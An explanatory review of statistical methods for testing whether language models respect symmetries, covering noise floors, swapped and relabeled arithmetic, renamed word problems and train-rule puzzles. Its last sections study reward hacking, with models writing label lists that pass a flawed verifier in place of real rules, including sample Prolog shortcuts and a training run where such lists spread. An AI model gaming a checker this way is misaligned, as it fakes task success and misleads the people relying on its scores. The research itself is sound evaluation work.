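| Model | Same order, two answers | Different orders, two answers | Any change across four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
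| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8 | 21.0 | 34.2 |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers more often under reordering than under repetition by more than chance would explain. The last column shows why both rates in a comparison have to be based on the same number of answers. A change somewhere among four answers is more likely than a change between two, so comparing GPT-5.6 Terra's 11.6 percent with its 6.2 percent would suggest a large effect of order where there is little or none.

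Subtracting noise can make a very noisy model look robust. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 models as judges of other models' output, both rewording the instructions and repeating them unchanged. When rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating under both wordings 62 percent of the time, and Llama 3 8B 67 percent. But DeepSeek's ratings matched on only 67 percent of exact repeats, so its estimated loss from rewording was 5 points. Llama's ratings matched on every repeat, so its estimated loss was 33 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret a result when a model gives the same answer on less than 90 percent of repeats.

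A model that never varies on repeats is also suspect. It may be decoding at or near temperature zero, and if so, any switch between two almost equally likely answers when the wording changes counts as an effect of wording.

### Testing for a lean in one direction

Sometimes the hypothesis predicts which order should do better. If the training text usually put the larger number first, a case table built from it should be more reliable on 47 + 38 than on 38 + 47. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, checks for such a lean. Let b be the number of pairs that are right only with the larger number first, and c the number that are right only with the smaller number first. If order makes no difference, each of these pairs is equally likely to fall on either side, whether the sum is easy or hard. The test statistic is

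(b − c)² / (b + c),

and values above 3.84 occur about 5 percent of the time by chance. A split of 110 to 70 gives 8.9, which would happen by chance about 3 times in 1,000.

With few pairs, the choice of version matters. For a split of 12 to 4, the p-value (the chance of a split at least this lopsided if order makes no difference) is 0.077 with the exact version of the test, 0.046 with the ordinary version, and 0.049 with the mid-p version, a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed split. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and preferred the ordinary and mid-p tests because the exact test too often misses real differences.

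McNemar's test can't detect violations that cancel out. A table with gaps scattered at random might produce 300 stable violations in each direction, and both the statistic and the difference in average accuracy would be zero. So the test is useful for finding a directional bias, but a null result doesn't show that a model respects the symmetry. The tester also has to define the two directions by some feature of the question, such as which number is larger. If "first order" just means whichever version the tester wrote first, a real bias can average out.

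### Linked questions and sample size

Statistical formulas usually treat each pair as independent evidence. This is wrong when a test includes ten rewordings of each question, because a model that is unsure of the answer may fail on several of them together. Suppose 100 questions with ten rewordings each give 1,000 pairs and a violation rate of 18 percent. If the pairs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 2.4 points either way. If all ten rewordings of a question always succeed or fail together, there are only 100 independent observations, and the interval is 7.5 points either way. Miller found a similar gap on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, where accounting for the correlation between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error.

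One remedy is to resample whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. The tester draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs that belong to each, and recalculates the violation rate. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results gives the interval. The paper also tests the whole analysis by running it on two sets of answers from the same model. If it reports a difference, something is wrong with the analysis.

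Models can also be linked, because those from the same company share training data and methods. Seven of the 25 judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested came from one company. The loss from rewording was above the researchers' threshold on all four tasks when the analysis treated the judges as independent, but on only two when it allowed for the links between them.

The number of questions a test needs depends on the noise floor. The standard formula, which Miller sets out for comparing models, divides the variance of the difference by the square of the effect and multiplies the result by about 7.85. With that many questions, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 percent significance level. The table applies the formula to the excess of disagreement over the noise floor, assuming that the questions are unlinked and that the two rates come from separate answers.

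| Excess over the noise floor | Questions needed, noise floor 2% | Questions needed, noise floor 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 270 | 1,000 |
| 2 points | 1,100 | 6,000 |
| 1 point | 3,800 | 24,000 |

Many published tests are too small to reliably detect the effects they target. In *JudgeSense*, 36 of the 87 results that passed the 90 percent threshold were smaller than the smallest effect the test could reliably detect with that model and task. Bellibatlu and colleagues rightly treat these results as uninformative rather than as evidence of no effect.

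Collecting more answers per question reduces noise up to a point. In Miller's example, where accuracy is spread evenly across questions, going from one answer to two cuts the variance of a model's average score by a third, and four answers cut it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so some repetition is generally worthwhile.

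A search for stable violations needs fewer questions, because slips almost never produce them. If 1 percent of a model's pairs are stable violations, a random sample of 300 pairs has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If the tester finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 500 pairs in a set of 50,000.

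## Testing arithmetic by swapping operands and relabeling digits

*Basic Arithmetic Properties in the Space of Language Model Prompts* (Krubiński, 2023), a workshop paper, tested whether language models give the same result, on average, for 13 + 37 as for 37 + 13. The models were OPT, a family of open models with up to 66 billion parameters, and OpenAI's davinci-002, with 175 billion. Each prompt contained three solved problems and a fourth to complete. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy was 20.6 percent when the numbers were in random order, 20.5 percent when sorted, and 20.9 percent when the examples were sorted and the last problem was reversed. On addition, davinci-002 scored about 99 percent in every order.

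Equal averages don't show that individual pairs agree, since violations in opposite directions cancel out.

Adding parentheses, which shouldn't change a sum either, had a larger effect. On sums of three numbers, davinci-002 was right 99 percent of the time without parentheses, 96 percent with them around the last two numbers, and 76 percent with them around the first two. Only the last layout changed the number of tokens in the question, from six to seven, so Krubiński suspects that the drop comes from how the model splits text into tokens. If so, the model failed a symmetry test for a reason unrelated to the method it uses to add.

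### 50,000 swapped pairs at temperature zero

Yan and colleagues tested each sum in both orders and compared the results pair by pair. Their 100,000 sums form 50,000 pairs and include every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, sums of equally long numbers with 3 to 20 digits, and extra sums of very large numbers. The prompt asked for a step-by-step solution and then the answer. The published swap counts cover seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, but not the commercial models included elsewhere in the study.

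The paper's abstract reports violations in up to 20 percent of cases, which is roughly the average for the three smallest models at temperature zero. In that setting, a pair counted as a violation if the model got one order right and the other wrong in at least five of ten attempts. The table compares these counts with the number of mismatches expected from random slips at each model's accuracy, calculated with the formula from the previous section.

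| Model | Accuracy (%) | Violations counted | Expected from slips, one direction | Expected from slips, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 33.0 | 11,918 | 11,046 | 22,093 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 43.3 | 13,324 | 12,278 | 24,556 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 7,442 | 7,055 | 14,110 |

The expected values are in two columns because the paper describes the count in two ways. According to the table's caption, a violation is a pair where the model gets A + B right and B + A wrong. The main text adds "or vice versa", which doubles the expected number.

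If the caption is right, the counts are only 5 to 9 percent higher than slips would produce. That comparison assumes that the models are as accurate at temperature zero as in the paper's main results, which mostly come from a temperature of 0.7. It also assumes that success in one order is independent of success in the other, and that all the sums are equally hard. The last assumption is false, since Qwen2.5-7B gets 99 percent of three-digit sums right but only 58 percent of twenty-digit ones. A rough correction that treats lengths from 3 to 20 digits as equally common lowers Qwen's expected count to about 6,000 in one direction, which would leave about 1,400 violations that slips don't explain.

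But the main text is more likely to be right. If slips are independent and accuracy is the same in both orders, at most a quarter of the pairs, or 12,500, can be right in the first order and wrong in the second. Llama3.1-8B's count is above that limit, and the real limit must be much lower for a model that gets most short sums right and most long ones wrong. If the counts include both directions, all three are far below what independent slips would produce, even after Qwen's is corrected for length. So the 20 percent figure is not good evidence that order matters. It doesn't show that order is irrelevant either, because sums of the same length also differ in difficulty, so the number expected from slips could be lower still.

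Answers also varied between attempts at temperature zero. Raising the threshold from five to ten attempts out of ten reduces Qwen's count from 7,442 to 3,402 and Llama3.1-8B's from 13,324 to 4,546. The threshold would make no difference if the ten answers were identical. These models wrote out their solutions, so a small rounding difference early in the text could lead to a different sum at the end.

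### Requiring ten out of ten

The counts at a temperature of 0.7 are more useful, because a pair is very unlikely to split ten to ten by chance at that temperature.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Violations, at least 5 of 10 | Violations, 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 33.0 | 1,678 | 1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 43.3 | 3,232 | 6 |
| Llama3-70B | 69.2 | 5,402 | 432 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 72.6 | 4,546 | 253 |
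| Llama3.3-70B | 79.6 | 5,086 | 1,771 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 3,961 | 151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1 | 812 | 25 |

Qwen2.5-7B's violations drop from 3,961 under the looser threshold to 151 under the stricter one, so about 96 percent of the original violations were not stable. The remaining 151 are far too many to be noise, since we would expect noise to produce less than one.

Llama3.3-70B has 1,771 stable violations, or 3.5 percent of its pairs. This is the strongest evidence in the study that order matters, but the paper's discussion omits it and instead gives the average for the three smallest models, which is 52 at this temperature. This evidence depends on the ten samples being independent. If the server had reused the same random seed, for example, ten matching answers would be much weaker evidence.

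Yan and colleagues observe that larger Llama models sometimes had more violations than smaller ones, and conclude that scale doesn't necessarily bring a deeper understanding of arithmetic. The stable violations have a simpler explanation. A model can only have one if it answers consistently, and the small models rarely do so on hard sums. Suppose swapping the numbers lowers a model's chance of success from 90 percent to 10 percent. Even with an effect that large, the chance of getting ten right answers before the swap and ten wrong ones after it is only 12 percent. So the fact that Llama3-8B had only one stable violation is not evidence that it respects the symmetry.

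The 1,771 violations more plausibly come from a procedure or a set of heuristics that handles the first number differently from the second, perhaps when copying or lining up the digits, than from a table that holds one order and lacks the other. Such a table is an unlikely cause because sums of numbers below 100 make up only about a tenth of the pairs, and a model with 80 percent accuracy overall should rarely get them wrong. Most of the other sums are too large for a table of whole sums to cover. Breaking the stable violations down by length would help to check whether the model handles the two numbers differently.

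### Adding in letters

For the relabeling test, Yan and colleagues made ten codes that replace each digit with its own symbol. In the code shown in the paper, 0 becomes u, 1 becomes d, 2 becomes a, and so on, so 1996 + 126 becomes dcce + dae. The prompt contains an addition table for the letters, with entries such as "v + v = du", then instructions for working through the columns and carrying, and two solved examples. It doesn't include a key matching letters to digits. The prompt is very close to Levesque's Book B, which he thinks is enough for learning to add.

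Accuracy fell sharply in every model tested both ways. The table gives selected results, in percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had one attempt at each of about 10,000 test questions.

| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81 | 7.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92 | 16.14 |
| GPT-4o | 93.39 | 9.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.07 | 5.97 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 79.63 | 4.01 |
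| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.19 | 27.19 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 43.34 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.23 | 10.97 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.10 | 9.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.07 | 10.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.16 | 55.99 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns of digits and have not learned an abstract rule for addition. They argue that a system with such a rule should be able to apply it to any ten symbols, especially when the prompt provides every fact it needs. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how information about a sum develops inside Llama-3-8B, cites the failures on swapped and relabeled sums as support for the view that models add by simple pattern matching.

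But the letters make the task harder in other ways. The model can look up each sum in an unfamiliar table of 55 facts, which lists each combination in only one order (a + d, for example, but not d + a). Adding a carry takes a second look-up. Or the model can work out the code, translate the letters into digits, add, and translate back. The prompt also asks it to keep its reasoning simple, which may discourage checking.

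Even a small error rate per column makes a long sum likely to come out wrong. A model that gets each column right 90 percent of the time will get 81 percent of two-digit sums right, but only 12 percent of twenty-digit ones. So a model with a low overall score may still be following the right procedure, but unreliably.

One of the paper's tables fits this explanation well. If Qwen2.5-7B had a fixed 74 percent chance of getting each column right, its accuracy would be about 55 percent on two-digit sums, 23 percent on five digits, 9 percent on eight and 4 percent on eleven. In groups centered on these lengths, its scores on sums written in letters were 55, 24, 9 and 4 percent. Yan and colleagues also remark that accuracy declines more steadily in letters than in digits, as one would expect from an algorithm that is harder to carry out on longer sums. But in another table, the same model scores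 29 percent on the shortest sums and almost zero on longer ones, and its overall score in letters is only 0.58 percent. These figures can't all describe the same test, so the match is weak evidence at most.

There is some evidence that losing track of intermediate results does not fully explain the models' errors. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked to write down the sum so far at every step, which should help if the difficulty is remembering those results, its accuracy on the shortest sums fell from 55 to 29 percent. Another test replaced digits with other digits, so that 0 might mean 1. This avoided unfamiliar symbols, but accuracy on the shortest sums was 1.3 percent. What the model has learned about ordinary digits seems to interfere with the instructions. That is good evidence that its arithmetic depends on particular symbols, but a system with a general procedure and a memorized table of single-digit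 sums could depend on them too. People who add by columns would also find it hard to treat every 0 as a 1, although most could probably manage with paper and enough time.

The study also scored individual steps, and these scores fell as steeply as final-answer accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for adding the digits in each column fell from 82 percent with ordinary digits to 3 percent with relabeled ones. If accurate, these scores would be strong evidence that the difficulty isn't just small errors piling up. However, another language model, Phi-4, assigned the scores by reading the solutions. With ordinary digits, Claude got 99.8 percent of the final answers right, so Phi-4 must have failed the column additions in about 18 percent of the sums Claude answered correctly. Either Phi-4 was unreliable or it penalized solutions that skipped steps.

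A better control would test the parts separately by asking the model to translate letters into digits and back without adding, to add single columns in letters, and to add ordinary digits with an equally long prompt. If the model did all of these almost perfectly but failed on whole sums far more often than the errors in the parts would predict, the problem would lie in the procedure. *Semantic Deception* (2025) takes a related approach, placing simple additions in contexts with increasing amounts of distracting meaning to see how accuracy changes.

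Models trained to reason at length before answering generally lost less accuracy when letters replaced the digits. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by training existing models on solutions from its reasoning model R1. The 70-billion-parameter version lost 47 points, compared with 76 for Llama3.3-70B. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 56 percent of the sums right with letters, but the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored less than two points higher than the standard version. Yan and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning helps models to abstract the principles of arithmetic. The training could also just help them to carry out many small steps without a mistake.

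### Accuracy by length

Yan and colleagues treat accuracy by length as a third test. They argue that a system using one algorithm should do equally well on sums of every length, or gradually worse as the numbers get longer. Many models instead did worse at 4 to 6 digits and then improved at 8 to 10. Yan and colleagues attribute this to separate heuristics for different lengths.

Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B hardly show this pattern. Its accuracy falls from 99 percent at three digits to 79 percent at nine, stays there until thirteen, and then falls to 52 percent at nineteen. The only clear recovery is at twenty digits, where it rises to 58 percent. A twenty-digit number below 2^64 must start with 1, so the leading column of these sums is always 1 + 1, which may make them a little easier.

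When accuracy recovers at 8 to 10 digits, tokenization could be the reason. Llama 3 reads up to three digits as one token, so a four-digit number splits into two tokens of unequal length, while a six-digit number can fill two tokens exactly. A model with a general procedure for adding these tokens might still be more accurate at some lengths than others. Uneven accuracy is therefore weak evidence against a rule unless the tester accounts for tokenization.

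The number of carries gives a more specific test, because a model that adds column by column and sometimes misses a carry should do worse on sums with more carries. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts) tested this by comparing sums with the same number of digits. Each additional carry lowered the odds of a right answer by about 19 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but had no clear effect for Phi-3.5-mini. *The Shape of Addition*, which studies sums of several numbers, traces some off-by-one errors to noisy carry values inside the model. This fits the idea that the model follows a procedure but sometimes makes mistakes in carrying it out.

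### Training on one notation

If a model uses the same method to add numbers written in digits and in letters, improving at one notation should help it with the other. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on sums in each notation. In supervised training the model learns to imitate correct solutions, and in preference training it learns to favor correct answers over incorrect ones.

| Training | Accuracy in digits (%) | Accuracy in letters (%) |
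|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00 | 0.58 |
| Digits, supervised | 97.17 | 0.00 |
| Digits, preference | 95.32 | 0.37 |
| Letters, supervised | 0.00 | 30.66 |
| Letters, preference | 50.73 | 24.10 |

Training on digits raised accuracy in digits by 12 to 14 points but did not improve it in letters. This counts against a shared method, although the extra skill might not have shown up if the model's main difficulty was using the letter table. The zero score in digits after supervised training on letters may only mean that the model was answering in letters, since it got even the very easy sums wrong.

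The results by length are stronger evidence for the paper's conclusion. After supervised training on letters, the model got 97 percent of sums with 1 to 3 digits right, 69 percent with 4 to 6, 23 percent with 7 to 9, 1 percent with 10 to 12, and none of the longer ones. A column procedure with the same error rate per column at every length would still have gotten about 84 percent of eleven-digit sums right. What the model learned from the letters therefore didn't extend to long sums, even though the same kind of training on digits produced 87 percent accuracy at 18 to 20 digits.

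Yan and colleagues also conclude that preference training, which they group with reinforcement learning, carries over to letters better than supervised training does. The table gives little support for this. After training on digits, the two methods score 0.37 percent and zero on letters, both below the untrained model. Preference training on letters preserved half of the model's accuracy on digits, but perhaps only because it changed the model less.

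With ordinary digits, the score Phi-4 gave Qwen2.5-7B for carrying fell from 74 percent to an average of 45 percent across three prompts that explained the rules of column addition. The paper presents this as a sign that models can't put abstract rules into practice. But two Llama models carried slightly better with some of these prompts than without them, and Qwen2.5-7B's score barely changed when it first explained the method in its own words. The prompts' explanations may have disrupted a method that already worked for Qwen, but the drop doesn't show whether that method was a rule.

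### Changing names and numbers in word problems

The names and numbers in a word problem can also be changed without changing its structure. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school mathematics problems, into templates. They filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each question. A new name should not change the answer, and new numbers should change it in a way that can be calculated from the template.

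Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, using prompts that included eight examples solved step by step. Most models did worse on the new versions of the test questions. Phi-2 fell from 53 to 41 percent and Gemma2-9B from 87 to 79, but GPT-4o stayed at 95. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The researchers saw the drops as a sign that test questions may have leaked into the training data, and suggested that models imitate solutions they have seen instead of reasoning logically.

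Ivanova and her co-authors objected that 100 original questions are too few to establish most of these drops. A model that gets about half of them right could easily score ten points higher or lower on another 100. They tested each model separately and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25. Of the other four, three did worse on the new versions and one did better. When they tested the models as a group, they found weak evidence of an overall decline.

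Two of the four significant results may also come from a mistake in the published table. Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version have identical scores and standard deviations on the new questions, but their scores on the originals differ by 17 points. The same is true of the two versions of Llama3-8B, except that their scores on the originals differ by 13 points. If someone copied the scores from one row to another, Gemma-7B's large loss and Llama3-8B's large gain may not be real.

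The new numbers also tend to be larger. In the paper's example template, the original question has 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that smaller numbers would raise Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting every arithmetic step right on this template from 82 to 87 percent. The model's overall drop was 6 points, so if the other templates were similar, the larger numbers could account for most of it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same change made a difference of less than one point.

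Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that arithmetic is not the main problem, since Gemma2-9B got 98 percent of the calculations in its own solutions right. They also rejected the comparison with tossing a coin, arguing that a person will get a question either always right or always wrong, whatever the names are, depending on whether they understand it. They therefore looked at the questions that Gemma2-9B had answered correctly in their original form, and found that it sometimes failed when only the names changed. They accept that the drops in accuracy they reported are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

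Comparing each question with its renamed versions is closer to a proper symmetry test than comparing averages. But requiring perfect consistency is too strict, because a model that reasoned well and slipped once in twenty questions would also fail. To distinguish such slips from memorization, a tester would need to measure the model's noise floor on the original questions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models using an analysis that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. They found a significant change in 8 models, more than the earlier critics had found. They also confirmed that the numbers in the new questions are larger overall. When they controlled for this, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8. That doesn't prove that large numbers caused the drops, because a real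 effect can lose significance, particularly with only 100 original questions.

Długosz and colleagues then tried four new styles for the worked examples. In five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the new styles. Phi-2's drop persisted when it solved problems in words but disappeared when it wrote a Python program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that the drop came from trouble with calculation. Długosz and colleagues attribute the drop to learned patterns alone in only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, and even there they can't rule out that the models were just very sensitive to the format of the prompt. All the models they tested have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from the time of the original study or earlier.

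### Newer models

The swap counts cover open models from 2024, and the letter test goes up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, from early 2025. Applying either result to current models would require a new test. For word problems, the more recent *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 alongside GPT-4o, mainly on another change from the original study, the addition of a clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and several models subtracted the five that were smaller than average. GPT-4o's accuracy had fallen from 95 to 63 percent on such questions.

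The original questions with added clauses were not public, so the new study had Claude Opus 4.6 write clauses for 945 questions. On the full set, accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. But many of the clauses could reasonably matter. If a problem gives a price and adds that the item was on sale for €12 last month, a reader may wonder which price to use. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant, and on those questions the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be due to chance.

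The result supports the view that many of the earlier failures came from a faulty transformation, but the filtering method weakens this evidence. A clause that causes errors in one language model is likely to do so in others, so using GPT-5.5 to remove doubtful clauses may also have removed the irrelevant ones that are most misleading. Claude Opus 4.6's choices of which clauses to keep agreed only weakly with GPT-5.5's, though the drops were not statistically significant with either selection. With only 117 questions, the test could also miss a real drop of a few points. Blind human review would be a better way to decide which clauses are irrelevant.

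## Testing written rules by renaming the objects they describe

In the arithmetic tests, the tester sees only the model's answers and must infer which method produced them. Other tasks ask the model to write the method down, so anyone who reads the answer can see a case table. But a person can't read thousands of answers, and a program that checks them may accept a table where the task called for a rule.

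### Two trains and a red car

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) introduced SLR-Bench, a collection of about 19,000 puzzles about trains. In each puzzle, the model is given descriptions of some trains and their cars, along with which trains go east and which go west, and has to write the shortest rule that separates them in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The puzzles range in difficulty from two trains and a rule with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five.

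Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, give a small example. Train0 has a red car, car0, and goes east. Train1 has a blue car, car1, and goes west. One correct answer is

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).

Here ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and", so a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. But a model could also write

eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).

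This is a case table with two entries, so it is useless for a third train. The model could produce it without memorizing anything during training, because the question contains both labels.

The same rule can be written in many ways, so a checker can't just compare the model's rule with the intended one. According to its designers, the SLR-Bench checker runs the model's answer and tests whether it labels every eastbound train as eastbound and no westbound train as eastbound. They call this "a perfect symbolic judge", but an answer that only lists each train's label also passes.

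### One answer, two checks

Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, which Helff and colleagues introduced in the 2026 paper, adds a second check. The model answers once, and a program runs the answer on the original puzzle. The program then runs the same answer on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name but keeps its color, length and other attributes. In the example, train0 and car0 become t1 and c1. An answer that passes the first check but fails the second counts as a "reward shortcut".

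The rule still works on the copy. Prolog finds that t1 has a red car, c1, and derives that t1 is eastbound. The list still yields "train0 is eastbound", but the copy has no train0, and nothing in the list applies to t1.

In the notation used earlier, let x be the puzzle, g the renaming, and H(x) the set of trains that the written answer H labels as eastbound. An answer that doesn't depend on names satisfies

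H(gx) = gH(x).

For the rule, both sides are {t1}. For the list, the left side is {train0} and the right side is {t1}.

Some lists look more like rules. On one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote an answer of this form:

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1); ...; has_car(T,car10_1).

The semicolon means "or", so a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or one of the other named cars. Each car belongs to only one train, so naming the car identifies the train. The answer has a variable and a list of conditions, as the puzzle requires, so a checker that tested only its form would accept it. It fails on the copy because the cars have new names too, but it would have passed if only the trains had been renamed.

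The program reuses the original answer because a model given the renamed puzzle and asked again could simply list the new names. Its two answers would then match under the renaming, and the test would find no violation.

Reusing the answer also avoids two problems with the arithmetic tests. The program gives the same result every time, so the tester doesn't need a noise floor to show that a particular answer depends on names. And the new names never appear in the model's input, so unfamiliar symbols can't cause a failure.

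The test can still miss a table that identifies each train by its description, such as "the train with two short red cars, or the train with a long white car and no roof". In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) studied a similar task in which models write logical formulas that can't name individual objects, so all the formulas would pass the renaming test. Some were long collections of special cases that fitted all the given examples. For the same problems, compact formulas were right on 86.9 percent of new examples and long ones on 12.5 percent.

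Trying the answer on new trains would catch such tables, but it can also reject reasonable rules. In the two-train example, "eastbound if it has a red car" and "eastbound if it has no blue car" both fit the facts. They disagree about a train whose only car is green, and the puzzle gives no reason to prefer either rule.

### Which models wrote lists

Helff and colleagues gave 14 models 1,000 puzzles each, spread evenly over 20 difficulty levels, to find out whether shortcuts come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts many tasks, a program checks the answers, and training makes the passing answers more likely. The table shows some of the results. "Solved" means the answer passed both checks.

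| Model | Solved, levels 11–20 (%) | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.5 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 59.0 | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 36.5 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 17.0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.5 | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 6.5 | 3 | 10 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

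The eight models that Helff and colleagues classify as not trained with RLVR, including GPT-4o and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. Finding the rules doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o solved almost none of the harder puzzles. It could have passed the first check by copying the labels from the question, but it didn't, so difficulty alone doesn't make a model list labels instead of stating a rule.

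Shortcuts were much more common on hard puzzles, with 40 in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. GPT-5-nano produced about three-quarters of them, but the pattern holds without it. They also increased with the amount of reasoning. GPT-5-mini produced 0 at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. (The counts in the paper's own table add up to 41, 459 and 83, a negligible difference.)

A checker that looked only at labels would have ranked the models very differently, putting GPT-5-nano (about 74 percent) ahead of GPT-5 (64 percent) on levels 11 to 20. The published SLR-Bench leaderboard gives GPT-5-nano only 10 and 2 percent on the two harder tiers, so its scoring apparently rejected the lists.

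The evidence linking shortcuts to RLVR is weaker than the totals suggest. OpenAI doesn't disclose enough about its training, so the classification of its models is an assumption. Among the models whose training is public, OLMo-3 produced no shortcuts after RLVR, and OLMo-3.1 produced 13 after more RLVR. That fits the hypothesis, but it is a single comparison with a small count.

No outside group seems to have repeated the test. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, from the same researchers, extends it to 56 combinations of model and effort level. Thirty show no shortcuts, including GPT-5.4 Mini, a newer model, as well as Gemini-3-flash-preview, which solves about as many puzzles as GPT-5. Only nine show more than ten, and eight of those use OpenAI models. Shortcuts therefore seem specific to certain models rather than common to all models that reason at length.

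The leaderboard also complicates the result about effort, because the number of shortcuts doesn't always rise with more reasoning. GPT-5-nano goes from 70 shortcuts at low effort to 368 at medium and 325 at high, and the open model GPT-OSS 120B goes from 4 to 57 and back down to 11. Between medium and high effort, the share of level 11 to 15 puzzles that GPT-OSS solved also rose from 26 to 58 percent, so more reasoning can help a model find the rule as well as the shortcut.

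### Changing only the checker

To test whether the checker can cause the shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench. One copy's reward came from the check on the original puzzle, and the other's came from the check on the renamed puzzle. The runs were otherwise identical, and each lasted about 500 steps. The researchers tracked both scores in both runs, each out of a maximum of 10.

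In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original puzzles kept rising while the score on the renamed ones leveled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. If each answer earned either 10 points or nothing, about 35 percent of the answers were shortcuts by the end. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

This is much better evidence than the comparison between models because the two copies started out identical, but it is still only one pair of runs with a small model. The released version of OLMo-3 7B also went through RLVR and produced no shortcuts, so this kind of training doesn't seem to be enough. The checker also has to accept lists, and the model has to discover that lists are accepted.

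An imperfect checker doesn't always have this effect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a similar experiment with programming problems. One group of small models earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests. The original tests accepted some wrong programs, but their share didn't grow over 400 training steps. The models had made the same kinds of mistakes before training, and the two groups ended up almost equally accurate on new problems.

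Gupta and Joshi (2026) offer a way to reconcile these results in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. They argue that the most important factor is whether the model can learn to trigger the checker's mistakes, not how often the checker makes them. Listing the labels works on every train puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to list them again. In Zhang's experiment, by contrast, a wrong program that passed one problem's tests probably didn't help much with the next problem.

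Models may also differ in how readily they pick up such habits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced less cheating on coding problems than the researchers had expected. After training directly on examples of cheating, GPT-OSS models cheated on other kinds of problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. The leaderboard suggests a similar difference, with up to 57 shortcuts for GPT-OSS and at most 3 for the newer Qwen 3.5.

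### A list is not proof that the model couldn't find the rule

A case table in arithmetic would explain how the model gets its answers, but in the train puzzles the table is the answer itself. The model may have written it because similar answers earned rewards in training. GPT-5-mini at high effort wrote 82 lists of cases on the harder puzzles, but it found real rules for 59 percent of those puzzles. It can therefore find rules, and a list on one puzzle doesn't show that it would have failed to find a rule there.

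It might have failed, though. The lists appear mostly on hard puzzles, as we would expect if models use them when they struggle to find a rule. In the training experiment, the score on renamed puzzles leveled off instead of falling, which suggests that lists mostly replaced wrong answers, not good rules. Still, some hard puzzles can be solved. In *ReaComp* (2026), a symbolic solver (a program that searches for rules) solved 30 to 50 percent of the puzzles at levels 16 to 20.

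To find out whether the model wrote a list because it couldn't find the rule, a tester could repeat those puzzles and tell it that the answer must also work for trains it hasn't seen. If the model then found the rule, the list was a choice of strategy. If it failed again, inability would be more likely, although the model might also have kept listing out of habit.

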